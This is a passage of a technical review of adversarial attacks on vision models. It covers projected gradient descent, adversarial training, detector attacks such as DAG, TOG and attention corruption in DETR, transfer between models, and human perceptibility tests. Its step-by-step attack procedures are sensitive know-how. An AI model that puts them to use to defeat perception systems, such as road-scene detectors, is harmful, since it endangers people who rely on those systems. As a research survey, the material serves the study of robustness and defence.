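The attack that became the standard test is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it, although versions of it already existed. Its update rule is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. The attack goes as follows:

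1. Add random noise to the original image, with no value changing by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by α, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project the result, so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
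6. If there is time, start again from new noise, and count the image as a failure for the model if any run fools it.

For example, a colour value might be 100 in the original, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The noise moves it to 105. The slope is positive, so the next two steps move it to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. By now the other pixels have changed too, and the slope at this one may have turned negative, in which case the next step moves it to 106. A one-step attack would have moved the value straight to 108 and stopped.

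This attack is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the allowed range, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, with lower loss between them. Yet the peaks were almost equally high, and no run found one that was much higher than the rest. They conjecture from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though they acknowledge that a rare, much higher peak could still exist.

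### Training on the attack

If the attack finds nearly the worst image each time, a developer can train on what it finds. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training images, and δ is limited by the budget. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training. In practice, each step of this adversarial training attacks the current images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions.

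Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on adversarial images from the one-step attack. On digits, this slightly improved accuracy on normal images, with the error falling from 0.94% to 0.84%. The defended network's 17.9% error rate under attack also looked good, but they measured it with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way learned to handle the narrow set of images that a single step produces, but had no resistance to attacks that take repeated steps. We can therefore probably infer little from the 17.9% about how the network would perform against stronger attacks.

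Training with projected gradient descent made classifiers more resistant to attack. An ordinary digit network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defended network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under a single 40-step attack. Running 100 steps from each of 20 different starts lowered its accuracy to 89.3%.

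On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the gains were smaller and accuracy on clean pictures fell further. The defended network was right on 87.3% of clean pictures, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after normal training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, so a developer who tested only with the one-step attack would have overstated its accuracy under attack by more than ten points. By the same argument as for Inception v3, the average distances that Carlini and Wagner report imply that their ordinary CIFAR-10 network would be at most about 25% accurate at this budget.

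The network also had to be big. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attack, some predicted the same class for every picture, although the same networks learned well from normal images. The protection also didn't extend to changes much larger than those used in training. The defended digit network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed the training value of 0.3.

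Later researchers wanted a common test because so many defences had looked good only against weak attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard presented in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, scores defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. Its maintainers count more than 2,000 papers on robustness and say it is still unclear which approaches work. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2019 model used as an example in RobustBench's documentation keeps 59.53% accuracy under attack. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues at 71.1%, though that entry is three years old and may not be the record.

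This is progress, but it still leaves more than a quarter of the tiny images misclassified on a task with only ten classes. The scores also apply to only one budget and one kind of change, so 71.1% on this test does not guarantee similar accuracy at 16/255 or against an adversarial patch.

### What people can see

The budgets so far range from 1/255 for photographs to more than a quarter of the brightness range for digits, and papers often call changes across this whole range "imperceptible". But the size of a budget doesn't always match how visible the change is. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts without anyone noticing. A faint regular pattern in a clear sky can be obvious even when it changes pixel values by only a few units.

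Researchers usually defend large perturbation budgets for digit images on the grounds that a person can still read the number. Goodfellow and colleagues make this argument because each pixel in those images is more or less ink or no ink. Legibility is a reasonable criterion for calling the classifier wrong, but a person may still notice the change, and an altered image would pass inspection only if they could not see it.

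Few attack papers test whether people can see the perturbations. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* for M-Attack-V2, an attack they designed for commercial multimodal models. Participants saw 50 images in random order, half of them perturbed, and labelled each as "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups.

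| Budget | Perturbed images called perturbed | Clean images called clean |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that 58% of the perturbed images passed at 16/255, even though participants knew to look for changes. That matters if the attacker needs just one image to get through. But participants wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean images, so when they called an image perturbed, they were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 8/255 they were right about 80% of the time. Neither budget is strictly imperceptible to someone looking for changes, although most of the altered images escaped notice. Someone scrolling past would presumably notice fewer, and someone who could see the original alongside would notice more.

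A second test in the same paper produced figures of 30% for M-Attack and 32% for M-Attack-V2, but these are not detection rates. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255. All 40 were perturbed, but Zhao and colleagues told the participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. The four rates therefore had to average 50% however visible the changes were, so the test can only rank the attacks.

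The ranking is still informative because all four attacks had the same maximum-norm budget. Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack and 54% of those from another called SSA-CWA, both far higher than the shares for the two versions of M-Attack. Average change does not fully explain the order either, since SSA-CWA changed each value by about 15 units on average and AnyAttack by about 14. With ten participants the exact percentages are imprecise, but a 30-point gap between two attacks with nearly equal norms suggests that the pattern of a perturbation matters a good deal.

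The evidence that invisible changes fool classifiers is strongest for white-box attacks on ordinary classifiers, where a change of one or two units out of 255 is enough. None of these studies tested whether people notice changes that small, but they are at the limit of what the image file can record and considerably smaller than the ones most participants missed. Changes of 8/255 or 16/255, which much of the work on defended or hidden models uses, are less clearly invisible.

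### Whether an outsider could find the same error

White-box attacks on ordinary classifiers show that almost every image these classifiers get right is very close to one they get wrong. Keeping the weights secret does not remove these errors, but the white-box success rate can be a very poor guide to how easily someone without the weights could find them.

Mądry and colleagues tested how the source of the gradients affects an attack on their defended CIFAR-10 network. They kept the perturbation budget and the seven-step attack the same and changed only the network that supplied the gradients. The target's own gradients lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Gradients from a second network, trained separately in the same way, lowered it to 64.2%, and gradients from a copy with the same architecture but normal training lowered it only to 86.0%. An attacker using that last network would have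 lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, even though perturbations within the same budget could lower it by 37.3 points.

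## Experiments on object detectors with full access to the model

An attacker who has a detector's weights can compute gradients through it as easily as through a classifier. Choosing which quantity to raise or lower is harder, because a detector produces thousands of box scores, while a classifier gives a single answer.

### What an attack on a classifier leaves standing

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) write in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes overlap a typical object. Non-maximum suppression can select any of them, so an attacker must lower all their scores at once to hide a car from the detector.

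The boxes can also change during the attack. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, found that Faster R-CNN may propose different boxes once the image is perturbed, and may still label the new ones correctly. Many other boxes are possible, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 635 million rectangles, and the number grows with the square of the number of pixels.

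Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, give further reasons, based on how an object sits in its box, why two standard detectors still recognized printed stop signs that had fooled classifiers. The classifiers had received only the sign, cropped from the photograph (probably close to the sign's edges) and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. A detector has to find its own box and rarely places it exactly. If an intersection over union of 0.5 counts as correct, a box 90 pixels wide can sit 30 pixels to one side of the sign and still pass. A pattern tuned to one position in the crop may therefore be in a different position when the detector labels the box.

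The object's size in the picture varies too. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 2 units. Halving the image's width by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels removes the perturbation.

Lu and colleagues call parts of this speculation, and they did not test the effects separately. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), Chow, Liu and colleagues later isolated the effect of size. They computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN for images 600 pixels across, resized the altered images, and ran the same detector on them with the same weights. DAG is Xie and colleagues' attack, and TOG is Chow and colleagues' own. The figures are mAP in percent.

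| Image size in pixels | No attack | DAG | TOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 65.33 | 62.89 | 50.15 |
| 500 | 68.00 | 46.58 | 15.07 |
| 600 (original) | 67.37 | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| 800 | 67.76 | 13.75 | 3.86 |

Shrinking the image by a sixth undid most of DAG's effect but much less of TOG's. TOG changes nearly every pixel, by up to 8 units out of 255, while DAG changes about half of them, by smaller amounts. Resizing therefore hinders an attacker who doesn't know the size at which the detector will process the image, but how much depends on the attack.

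Lu and colleagues also point out that a detector uses an object's surroundings, which a tight crop removes. This context seems to protect better against a sticker on a sign than against the perturbations discussed here, since an attacker who can change every pixel can also change the road and the sky. Lu and colleagues suspect that a 32 by 32 crop is easy to attack because so few pixels need changing, whereas each prediction in the YOLO version they describe draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. That argument suits attacks that change a few pixels a lot, but when an attack changes every pixel slightly, more pixels also mean more small contributions to the total effect.

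### The odds of fooling every box

Suppose a perturbation fools each of 300 boxes with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it fools all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A 50% chance of fooling them all would require a success rate of about 99.8% on each box. With 3,000 boxes and a rate of 0.99, the chance of fooling them all is below one in a trillion.

If each of 300 boxes had a 99% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the chance of fooling them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But boxes on the same object share most of their features, so a perturbation that makes one box on a car read "sheep" will probably do the same to the next. In the extreme case, where the 300 boxes form five clusters and the boxes in each cluster are always fooled together, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Real detectors presumably fall between these two figures, and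 closer to 95% when the image contains few objects.

An attacker with the weights can also alter the image in small steps, checking after each one which boxes are still correct and aiming the next step at those.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie and colleagues built their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), on this idea. For each candidate box n, the attacker picks a wrong label, and then lowers the sum

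L = Σₙ [ f(correct label, box n) − f(wrong label, box n) ]

Here f is the detector's logit, or raw score, for a label on that box. Against Faster R-CNN the attack runs as follows:

1. Run the detector on the original image and collect the boxes that overlap a real object with an intersection over union above 0.1 and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1.
2. Draw a random wrong label for each class, so that, for example, every box on a car in this image gets "sheep".
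3. Find the active set, which consists of the boxes that the detector still labels correctly.
4. Compute the gradient that raises the wrong label's score and lowers the correct one's, and add it up over the active set only.
5. Scale the result so that its largest value is half a unit out of 255, and add it to the image.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when the active set is empty or after 150 rounds.

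Xie and colleagues mention the active set mainly as a way to save computation, but it also focuses the attack on boxes that are still labeled correctly. Suppose the correct label scores 4 higher than the wrong one on one box, 1 higher on a second, and 2 lower on a third, so the differences sum to 3. An attack on the plain sum could bring it down to −5 by pushing the third box from −2 to −10, and the detector would still label the first two boxes correctly. With the active set, the third box is left out of the gradient while its label is wrong and returns only if a later step makes the label correct again.

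The remaining problem is that the detector proposes new boxes once the image has changed. Faster R-CNN normally discards any proposed box whose overlap with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.70, which leaves about 300 per image. Xie and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.90 on the attacker's own copy, which left about 3,000. At a threshold of 0.70, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways from the other, both survive only if they are at least 18 pixels apart. At 0.90, about 5 pixels is enough. With the denser set, almost any new box will lie within a few pixels of one that the attack already causes the detector to misclassify, and will probably be misclassified too. Consistent with this reasoning, the detector's mAP fell further as the attack covered more boxes.

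Xie and colleagues tested four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection with 20 object classes. The versions combine two backbones with two training sets, one of which adds images from 2012.

| Backbone and training images | Original mAP | Under attack | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
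| VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The last column is a control, for which Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, keeping the same values in a different arrangement. The shuffled perturbations lowered mAP by less than half a point. The detectors therefore tolerate changes of this size very well, and fail only when the changes fit their weights. Extra training images raised accuracy on normal pictures but did not improve resistance, and both detectors trained on the larger set had lower mAP under attack than those trained on the smaller one.

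The perturbations were small, with the averages that Xie and colleagues report working out to a root-mean-square change of between 0.2 and 0.4 units per colour value. However, DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of the changes, and some values change far more than the average. The largest change in Chow and colleagues' tests was about 6 units. Xie and colleagues describe clipping the altered values to the range from 0 to 255 but don't mention rounding them to whole numbers. Because the average change is well below one unit, a perturbation might lose some of its effect when rounded and saved in an ordinary image file.

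### One-stage detectors

The original form of DAG needs a region proposal network, which YOLO and SSD lack, though later teams have run versions of it on one-stage detectors. Chow and colleagues designed TOG to work on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. It applies projected gradient descent to the detector's training loss. That loss already adds up errors in objectness, position and label over all the candidate boxes, so the attacker doesn't have to choose boxes.

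The attacker can also use one part of the loss to cause a particular kind of failure. To make objects vanish, TOG sets the correct answer in the objectness loss to an empty image and lowers the loss. To make the detector report objects that aren't there, it raises the same loss. To change labels, it keeps the true boxes as the target but replaces the true class with a chosen wrong one.

With a maximum perturbation of 8/255 and ten steps, the general version of TOG reduced mAP on Pascal VOC from 83.43 to 0.56 for YOLOv3, from 76.11 to 0.86 for SSD300, and from 67.37 to 2.64 for Faster R-CNN. It took 1.7 seconds per image on Faster R-CNN, compared with 8 seconds for DAG. The special versions did about as well. On YOLOv3, the vanishing attack, which removes detections, left an mAP of 0.32, and the fabrication attack, which adds false ones, left 0.25. When the attack targeted the least likely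 wrong label, fewer than 80% of objects received that label, although nearly all received some wrong label.

Other researchers have sometimes got weaker results. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG in a different software library and ran it for ten steps with a slightly larger budget of 10/255. On COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes, it reduced their YOLOv3 from 52.80 to 21.70 mAP and their Faster R-CNN from 58.10 to 25.80. Chow and colleagues had taken YOLOv3 from 54.16 to 3.52 on COCO with the smaller budget. A larger budget cannot make the best available perturbation weaker, so the gap must come from how the two attacks ran or from the particular weights they faced. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their version may differ from the original. If so, the 21.70 mAP reflects the limits of their attack more than YOLOv3's resistance to a good one.

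Recording the score after different numbers of attack steps can reveal this problem. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark covering many detectors, does this for up to 20 steps at 8/255. If mAP is still falling when the attack stops, the final score overstates the detector's robustness.

YOLOv3 and SSD are old designs, and there is less evidence on how small changes to the whole image affect newer one-stage detectors. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), whose targets include the much newer YOLOv8x, reports success rates of 93.25% on one-stage detectors and 92.47% on two-stage ones. In the same comparison, DAG also exceeded 90% on one-stage detectors but did worse on two-stage ones, so the second stage may offer some protection against weaker attacks. These success rates can't be compared with the mAP figures above. *Transferable Physical-World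 Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also covers YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, but it uses visible patches.

The loss functions in this work differ, but most sum over the whole output. *Fluently Lying* (2026) minimizes the sum of the detection confidences in all output cells, which is about the simplest loss possible. Wu and colleagues, whose attacks are visible patches, sum the square of (score + 1) over all boxes and ignore any score below −1. A box with a score of 2 contributes 9, a box at 0 contributes 1, and a box at −1 contributes nothing. The attack therefore acts mostly on the boxes most likely to remain detected, much as DAG does with its active set.

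Defences for detectors, like those for classifiers, seem to reduce accuracy on normal images. *LipSSD* (2026) presents versions of SSD that limit how much the output can change when the input changes. It tested them on Pascal VOC with attacks of up to 100 steps and a Euclidean limit of 3.0 on the change to each image. For a 300 by 300 colour image scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 1.5 units out of 255 per value if spread evenly. The version that withstood attacks best also lost the most accuracy on normal images, while a milder version lost less and still withstood attacks better than the standard SSD.

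### Detection transformers

Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD, an attack designed for hidden models, on seven detectors with full access to each. DETR lost only 8.01% of its mAP, the least of all, while a small version of YOLOv3 lost 43.38%. They concluded that stronger detectors such as DETR tend to be relatively robust. DETR makes only about 100 predictions per image and does not use non-maximum suppression, so it should have been one of the easier detectors to attack if the number of boxes were the main source of difficulty.

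A better attack has since overturned that conclusion. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacks DETR's encoder, which sits between the backbone and the predictions. The encoder updates the features at each position of the image by mixing in features from other positions. It computes a raw score for every position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, which set how much each position contributes. This mechanism is known as attention. With four positions and raw scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the weights would be about 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, so nearly everything would come from the first position. If all four scores were 0, each position would get a weight of 0.25, and a point on a car would receive a blend of features from the whole picture.

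The attack is meant to produce this second situation. It runs DETR once on the original image and records the positions inside every box with a confidence above 0.5. It then uses projected gradient descent to bring the raw scores at these positions as close as possible to a target, such as all zeros. The loss is the average squared difference between the scores and the target, and contains no labels, boxes or confidences.

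Jayasundara and colleagues tried four targets on COCO's 5,000 validation images, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. DETR-R50 is the original DETR design with a ResNet-50 backbone. DINO-Swin-L is a more accurate descendant in which each position draws on only a few others. The figures are mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Target for the attention | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
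|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise with the same budget | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Equal weights everywhere | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Order of the scores reversed | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak moved to the least relevant position | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Scores shuffled | 2.58 | 9.22 |

In the worst case, DETR-R50 keeps about 2% of its original score, even with a smaller perturbation budget than the 10/255 that Nguyen and colleagues allowed. The earlier 8.01% result therefore reflects EBAD's weakness against this detector. Defensive distillation had also looked strong because the attacks on it were weak, until Carlini and Wagner used a better loss.

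Jayasundara and colleagues reduced a detector's mAP to 0.97 by attacking the raw scores, but only to 7.96 by attacking the final weights, because the conversion into weights flattens the gradient. Carlini and Wagner had found the same advantage in attacking a classifier's logits.

Size and accuracy offered limited protection. With equal weights as the target throughout, the attack reduced all eight transformers in the study to below 12 mAP. A version of DINO with more than a billion parameters held up best, falling from 62.1 to 11.56 mAP. It kept about a fifth of its score, much more than DETR-R50 did but still far too little to be useful.

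The change can also be much smaller than 8/255. On DETR-R50, a limit of 2/255 was enough to push mAP below 4.1, the score that the strongest previous attack reached with 8/255. The example of the pig and the wombat used the same 2/255 limit, which is well below the sizes at which participants in Zhao and colleagues' study spotted some of the altered images.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, because four quite different ways of disrupting it all work. The experiment doesn't fully establish this. A perturbation to the pixels must alter the backbone's features before it can alter the attention scores, so it changes the content that the encoder mixes as well as the weights. They report no attack on the backbone features alone with the same budget, which would help separate the effect on features from the effect on attention. UEA, an older attack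 on Faster R-CNN, partly targeted backbone features and reduced mAP to 18.07 in Chow and colleagues' tests. But it is a poor comparison because it changed some values by as much as 87 units and resizing weakened it.

### How much harder detectors are

The results on DETR show that an attack can reach a detector's boxes without listing them in the loss. Xie and colleagues reached every box by listing the boxes in the loss. Jayasundara and colleagues included no boxes in the loss and instead corrupted features on which all the predictions depend. Either way, the objective has to cover every box that could report the object, directly or through something the boxes share.

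Once it does, there is little sign that detectors need larger perturbations than classifiers. DAG's average change of 0.2 to 0.4 units is smaller than the 1.7 units that Szegedy and colleagues needed to turn photographs into ostriches for AlexNet. However, DAG's largest changes, at about 6 units, exceed the 1 unit that was enough against Inception v3. But the attacks had different goals and minimized different quantities, and none of these studies attacked a classifier and a detector with the same backbone under the same budget.

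Xie and colleagues say that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks, which label every pixel and so have fewer possible targets. Their results don't clearly support this. DAG needed an average of 47 and 41 rounds for two detectors, and 32 and 54 for two segmentation networks.

The argument that detectors are harder to attack rests mostly on their structure and on the poor results of attacks that ignore it. It holds fairly well for perturbations computed from a classifier's single label. The loss used to compute them has no term for a detector's other boxes, so they can defeat those boxes only if the boxes happen to depend on the same features. But a detector's structure gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights and a suitable loss, because every detector described here lost most of its accuracy to at least one such attack.

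## Experiments that carry a perturbation from one model to another

In published experiments, perturbations computed on a surrogate model fool the target model anywhere from almost never to almost always. Much of the difference comes from how closely related the two models are and whether the attack avoids overfitting to the surrogate.

### Between classifiers

In 2016, Liu and colleagues studied untargeted and targeted transfer and proposed computing each perturbation on several surrogates at once. A February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers about a hundred later attacks. It uses 1,000 photographs, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and usually ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and measures how often other classifiers mislabel the altered images.

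Plain repeated gradient steps transfer badly because they follow every bump in the surrogate's loss. Momentum reduces this problem by keeping a running total of the gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

L is the loss, and ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Dividing by this sum puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. The attack then moves each colour value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of g. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled slopes at one colour value over three steps are +3, +2 and −1. Without momentum, the attack would move the value up, up and down. With momentum, the total after the third step is still +4, so the value moves up again despite a brief reversal that may be peculiar to the surrogate.

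Other attacks transform the image before computing each gradient. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image at random and pads it to a fixed size, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact alignment with the surrogate's pixel grid. OPS, the most successful attack in the benchmark, combines many transformations with random changes to the altered image. MEF searches for flat peaks in the surrogate's loss, where the perturbation still works if the image changes slightly. This fits Demontis and colleagues' argument that an attacker may climb a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss that is missing from the target's.

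The table gives untargeted success rates in percent. ViT is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them through attention. The last column is the average over the seven ordinary classifiers that the attack did not use.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Seven other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| Repeated steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
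| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 |

All but the one-step attack fool ResNet-50 almost every time, so the surrogate's failure rate is nearly useless for predicting transfer. The weak transfer in the upper rows is a limit of those attacks, since OPS carries over from ResNet-50 to ViT 90.6% of the time even though the two models have very different designs.

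The high rates come from changes of 16/255, which Zhao and colleagues' test showed are not reliably invisible. Smaller changes would presumably lower the rates. Many of the best attacks are slow because they compute gradients for many copies of the image at every step. Wang and colleagues warn that newer published weights for ResNet models resist attack better than the old ones, and that some studies test images without first saving them in an ordinary file format. Results from different papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the attack.

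Attack success is harder to judge on defended classifiers because the benchmark's formula counts every mislabelled image, including any that the target would get wrong without an attack. Plain repeated steps have a success rate of 39.7% against an adversarially trained classifier, and several other weak attacks also score about 40%, but most of that is probably the classifier's ordinary error. OPS reaches 60.9%, so its gain would be about 21 points, much less than against undefended models.

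Using several surrogates makes the perturbation rely on weaknesses they share. A momentum attack fooled the benchmark's four transformers 22.8% of the time on average when computed on ResNet-50 alone, and 54.4% of the time when computed on four convolutional networks together. A better attack on a single surrogate can fool the transformers even more often.

Targeted transfer is less reliable. OPS causes some error on the seven other classifiers 96.5% of the time on average, but it produces the chosen label only 23.7% of the time. An attack called SU produces the chosen label every time on ResNet-50 but only 5.4% of the time on the other seven. L2T, which learns a new combination of image transformations at each step, does best. It averages 77.6% on the other classifiers and 41.5% on ViT, though it took 300 steps instead of the 10 used for untargeted attacks. Targeted transfer between ordinary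 classifiers is therefore possible with only one surrogate if the attacker uses a suitable method. Against the adversarially trained classifier, L2T's rate falls to 0.2%.

Wang and colleagues' averages can be misleading because they include the models used to compute the perturbations. The basic ensemble attack averages a 26.2% targeted success rate but stays below 1% on each of the four transformers. Nearly all of that average comes from the convolutional networks, three of which the attack fools at least 98.9% of the time.

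### From a classifier to an object detector

An older experiment better fits the popular claim that perturbations made for classifiers do not affect detectors. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) used three standard attacks to compute perturbations on ImageNet classifiers, then gave the altered images to two object detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet (a one-stage detector). The perturbations had no visible effect on the detectors' output. However, the paper presents only example pictures as evidence, without the mAP figures that would reveal a small loss.

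Gurbaxani and Mishra attribute the failure to cropping. They had altered a photograph of a Labrador so that ResNet-50 labelled it "tennis ball" with a probability of 75.65%. Removing one line of pixels at the edge lowered this to 50.25%, and removing two more changed the label to "golden retriever". Rotating the altered image by one degree restored "Labrador retriever". They reason that a detector crops each object before classifying it and so destroys the perturbation in the same way.

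Both detectors compute features from the whole photograph before they label any box, so that description is not quite accurate. The sensitivity to small shifts still matters, because detectors often resize the photograph first, and resizing can weaken a perturbation considerably, as it did in Chow and colleagues' tests.

A bigger problem is that the tennis-ball perturbation also failed on VGG-16, another classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task. VGG-16 labeled the altered image a golden retriever. We can learn little about what changes when the target is a detector from an attack that doesn't transfer between these two classifiers. Gurbaxani and Mishra did get "tennis ball" from both by computing the perturbation on one and then continuing on the other. This made the distortion more visible, and they report no test of that image on the detectors.

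A stronger test would compute the perturbation with one of the better transfer attacks, apply it to a detector that shares the classifier's backbone, and compare the drop in mAP with the drop caused by random noise. For now, experiments with segmentation models provide some evidence about how perturbations transfer between tasks.

### Between object detectors

Xie and colleagues tested whether perturbations from their DAG attack carry over to detectors with different training images, backbones and designs. The table shows mAP in percent on Pascal VOC 2007. Both surrogates are versions of Faster R-CNN trained on the 2007 images. R-FCN, in the last two rows, is another two-stage detector.

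| Target | No attack | From the ZFNet surrogate | From the VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 56.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 | 59.31 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14 | 66.01 | 5.92 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 69.47 | 48.05 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-50 | 76.40 | 74.01 | 72.84 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 78.06 | 75.87 | 74.79 |

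The perturbation that reduced the ZFNet detector's score to nearly zero lowered the VGG-16 detector's by only about three points, even though the two have the same overall design, task and training images. Perturbations transferred much better between detectors with the same backbone but different training images, even when the training sets did not overlap. For example, a perturbation made for a ZFNet detector trained on 2007 images lowered the score of a ZFNet detector trained only on 2012 images from 56.03 to 25.40.

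Xie and colleagues also attacked segmentation networks and tested the resulting perturbations on detectors. A perturbation from a segmentation network with a VGG-16 backbone lowered the VGG-16 detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33. On the same pictures, one from the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63. Here, the perturbation transferred better from a network that shared the target's backbone than from one that shared its task.

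DAG stops as soon as the detector misclassifies every targeted box, and Tramèr and colleagues' measurements suggest that such minimal perturbations should transfer poorly. Xie and colleagues' results may therefore understate how well a larger perturbation would transfer.

Xie and colleagues lowered detection scores further by adding together perturbations from different networks. On R-FCN with ResNet-50, a perturbation from a ZFNet detector lowered the score by 4.1 points and one from a VGG-16 detector lowered it by 5.9, but their sum lowered it by 12.5. They suggest that different backbones produce nearly perpendicular perturbations, so adding them leaves the effect of each mostly intact. A sum of four perturbations, from two detectors and two segmentation networks, lowered the score of R-FCN with ResNet-101 from 80.20 to 64.52, although this test had only 110 images. The combined root-mean-square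 change was still only about 0.6 units out of 255.

### The part played by the backbone

A newer experiment uses a much larger budget and a wider range of models. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), who work at the chip company Qualcomm, mainly wanted to detect attacks by comparing the outputs of different models. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, they attacked six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, which find each object and trace its outline. They used 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 road scenes, then ran every model on every set of altered images.

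The table shows results for one perturbation set, computed on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, on eight of the eleven models. PVT and Swin-T are transformer backbones. The last column gives the share of the original mAP that remains.

| Target | Backbone | No attack | Under attack | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the surrogate) | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 1% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 8% |
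| Mask R-CNN, segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Mask R-CNN, segmentation | ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 20% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 25% |
| RetinaNet | PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 43% |
| Mask2Former, segmentation | Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 53% |

A detector's backbone predicts the damage much better than its task or the rest of its design. RetinaNet finds boxes differently from Faster R-CNN, and Mask R-CNN also traces outlines, but both lose over 90% of their mAP when they share the surrogate's backbone. Faster R-CNN with Swin-T keeps more than half of its mAP, even though it shares the surrogate's overall design. The loss with ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, falls in between.

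We would expect this pattern if the perturbation works mostly by disturbing backbone features, which the rest of the model uses whatever its task.

The rule is less clear for transformer backbones. Perturbations made on Mask2Former leave the Swin-based Faster R-CNN at 22.4 mAP, the weakest result of all eleven sources, although both models use Swin. In the other direction, the Swin-based Faster R-CNN lowers Mask2Former to 7.1 mAP, hardly better than the 7.3 that RetinaNet with ResNet-50 achieves. Mask2Former may be a poor source in general, since its perturbations also do the least damage to most other models. Only two of the models use Swin, so the evidence that backbones matter comes largely from ResNets.

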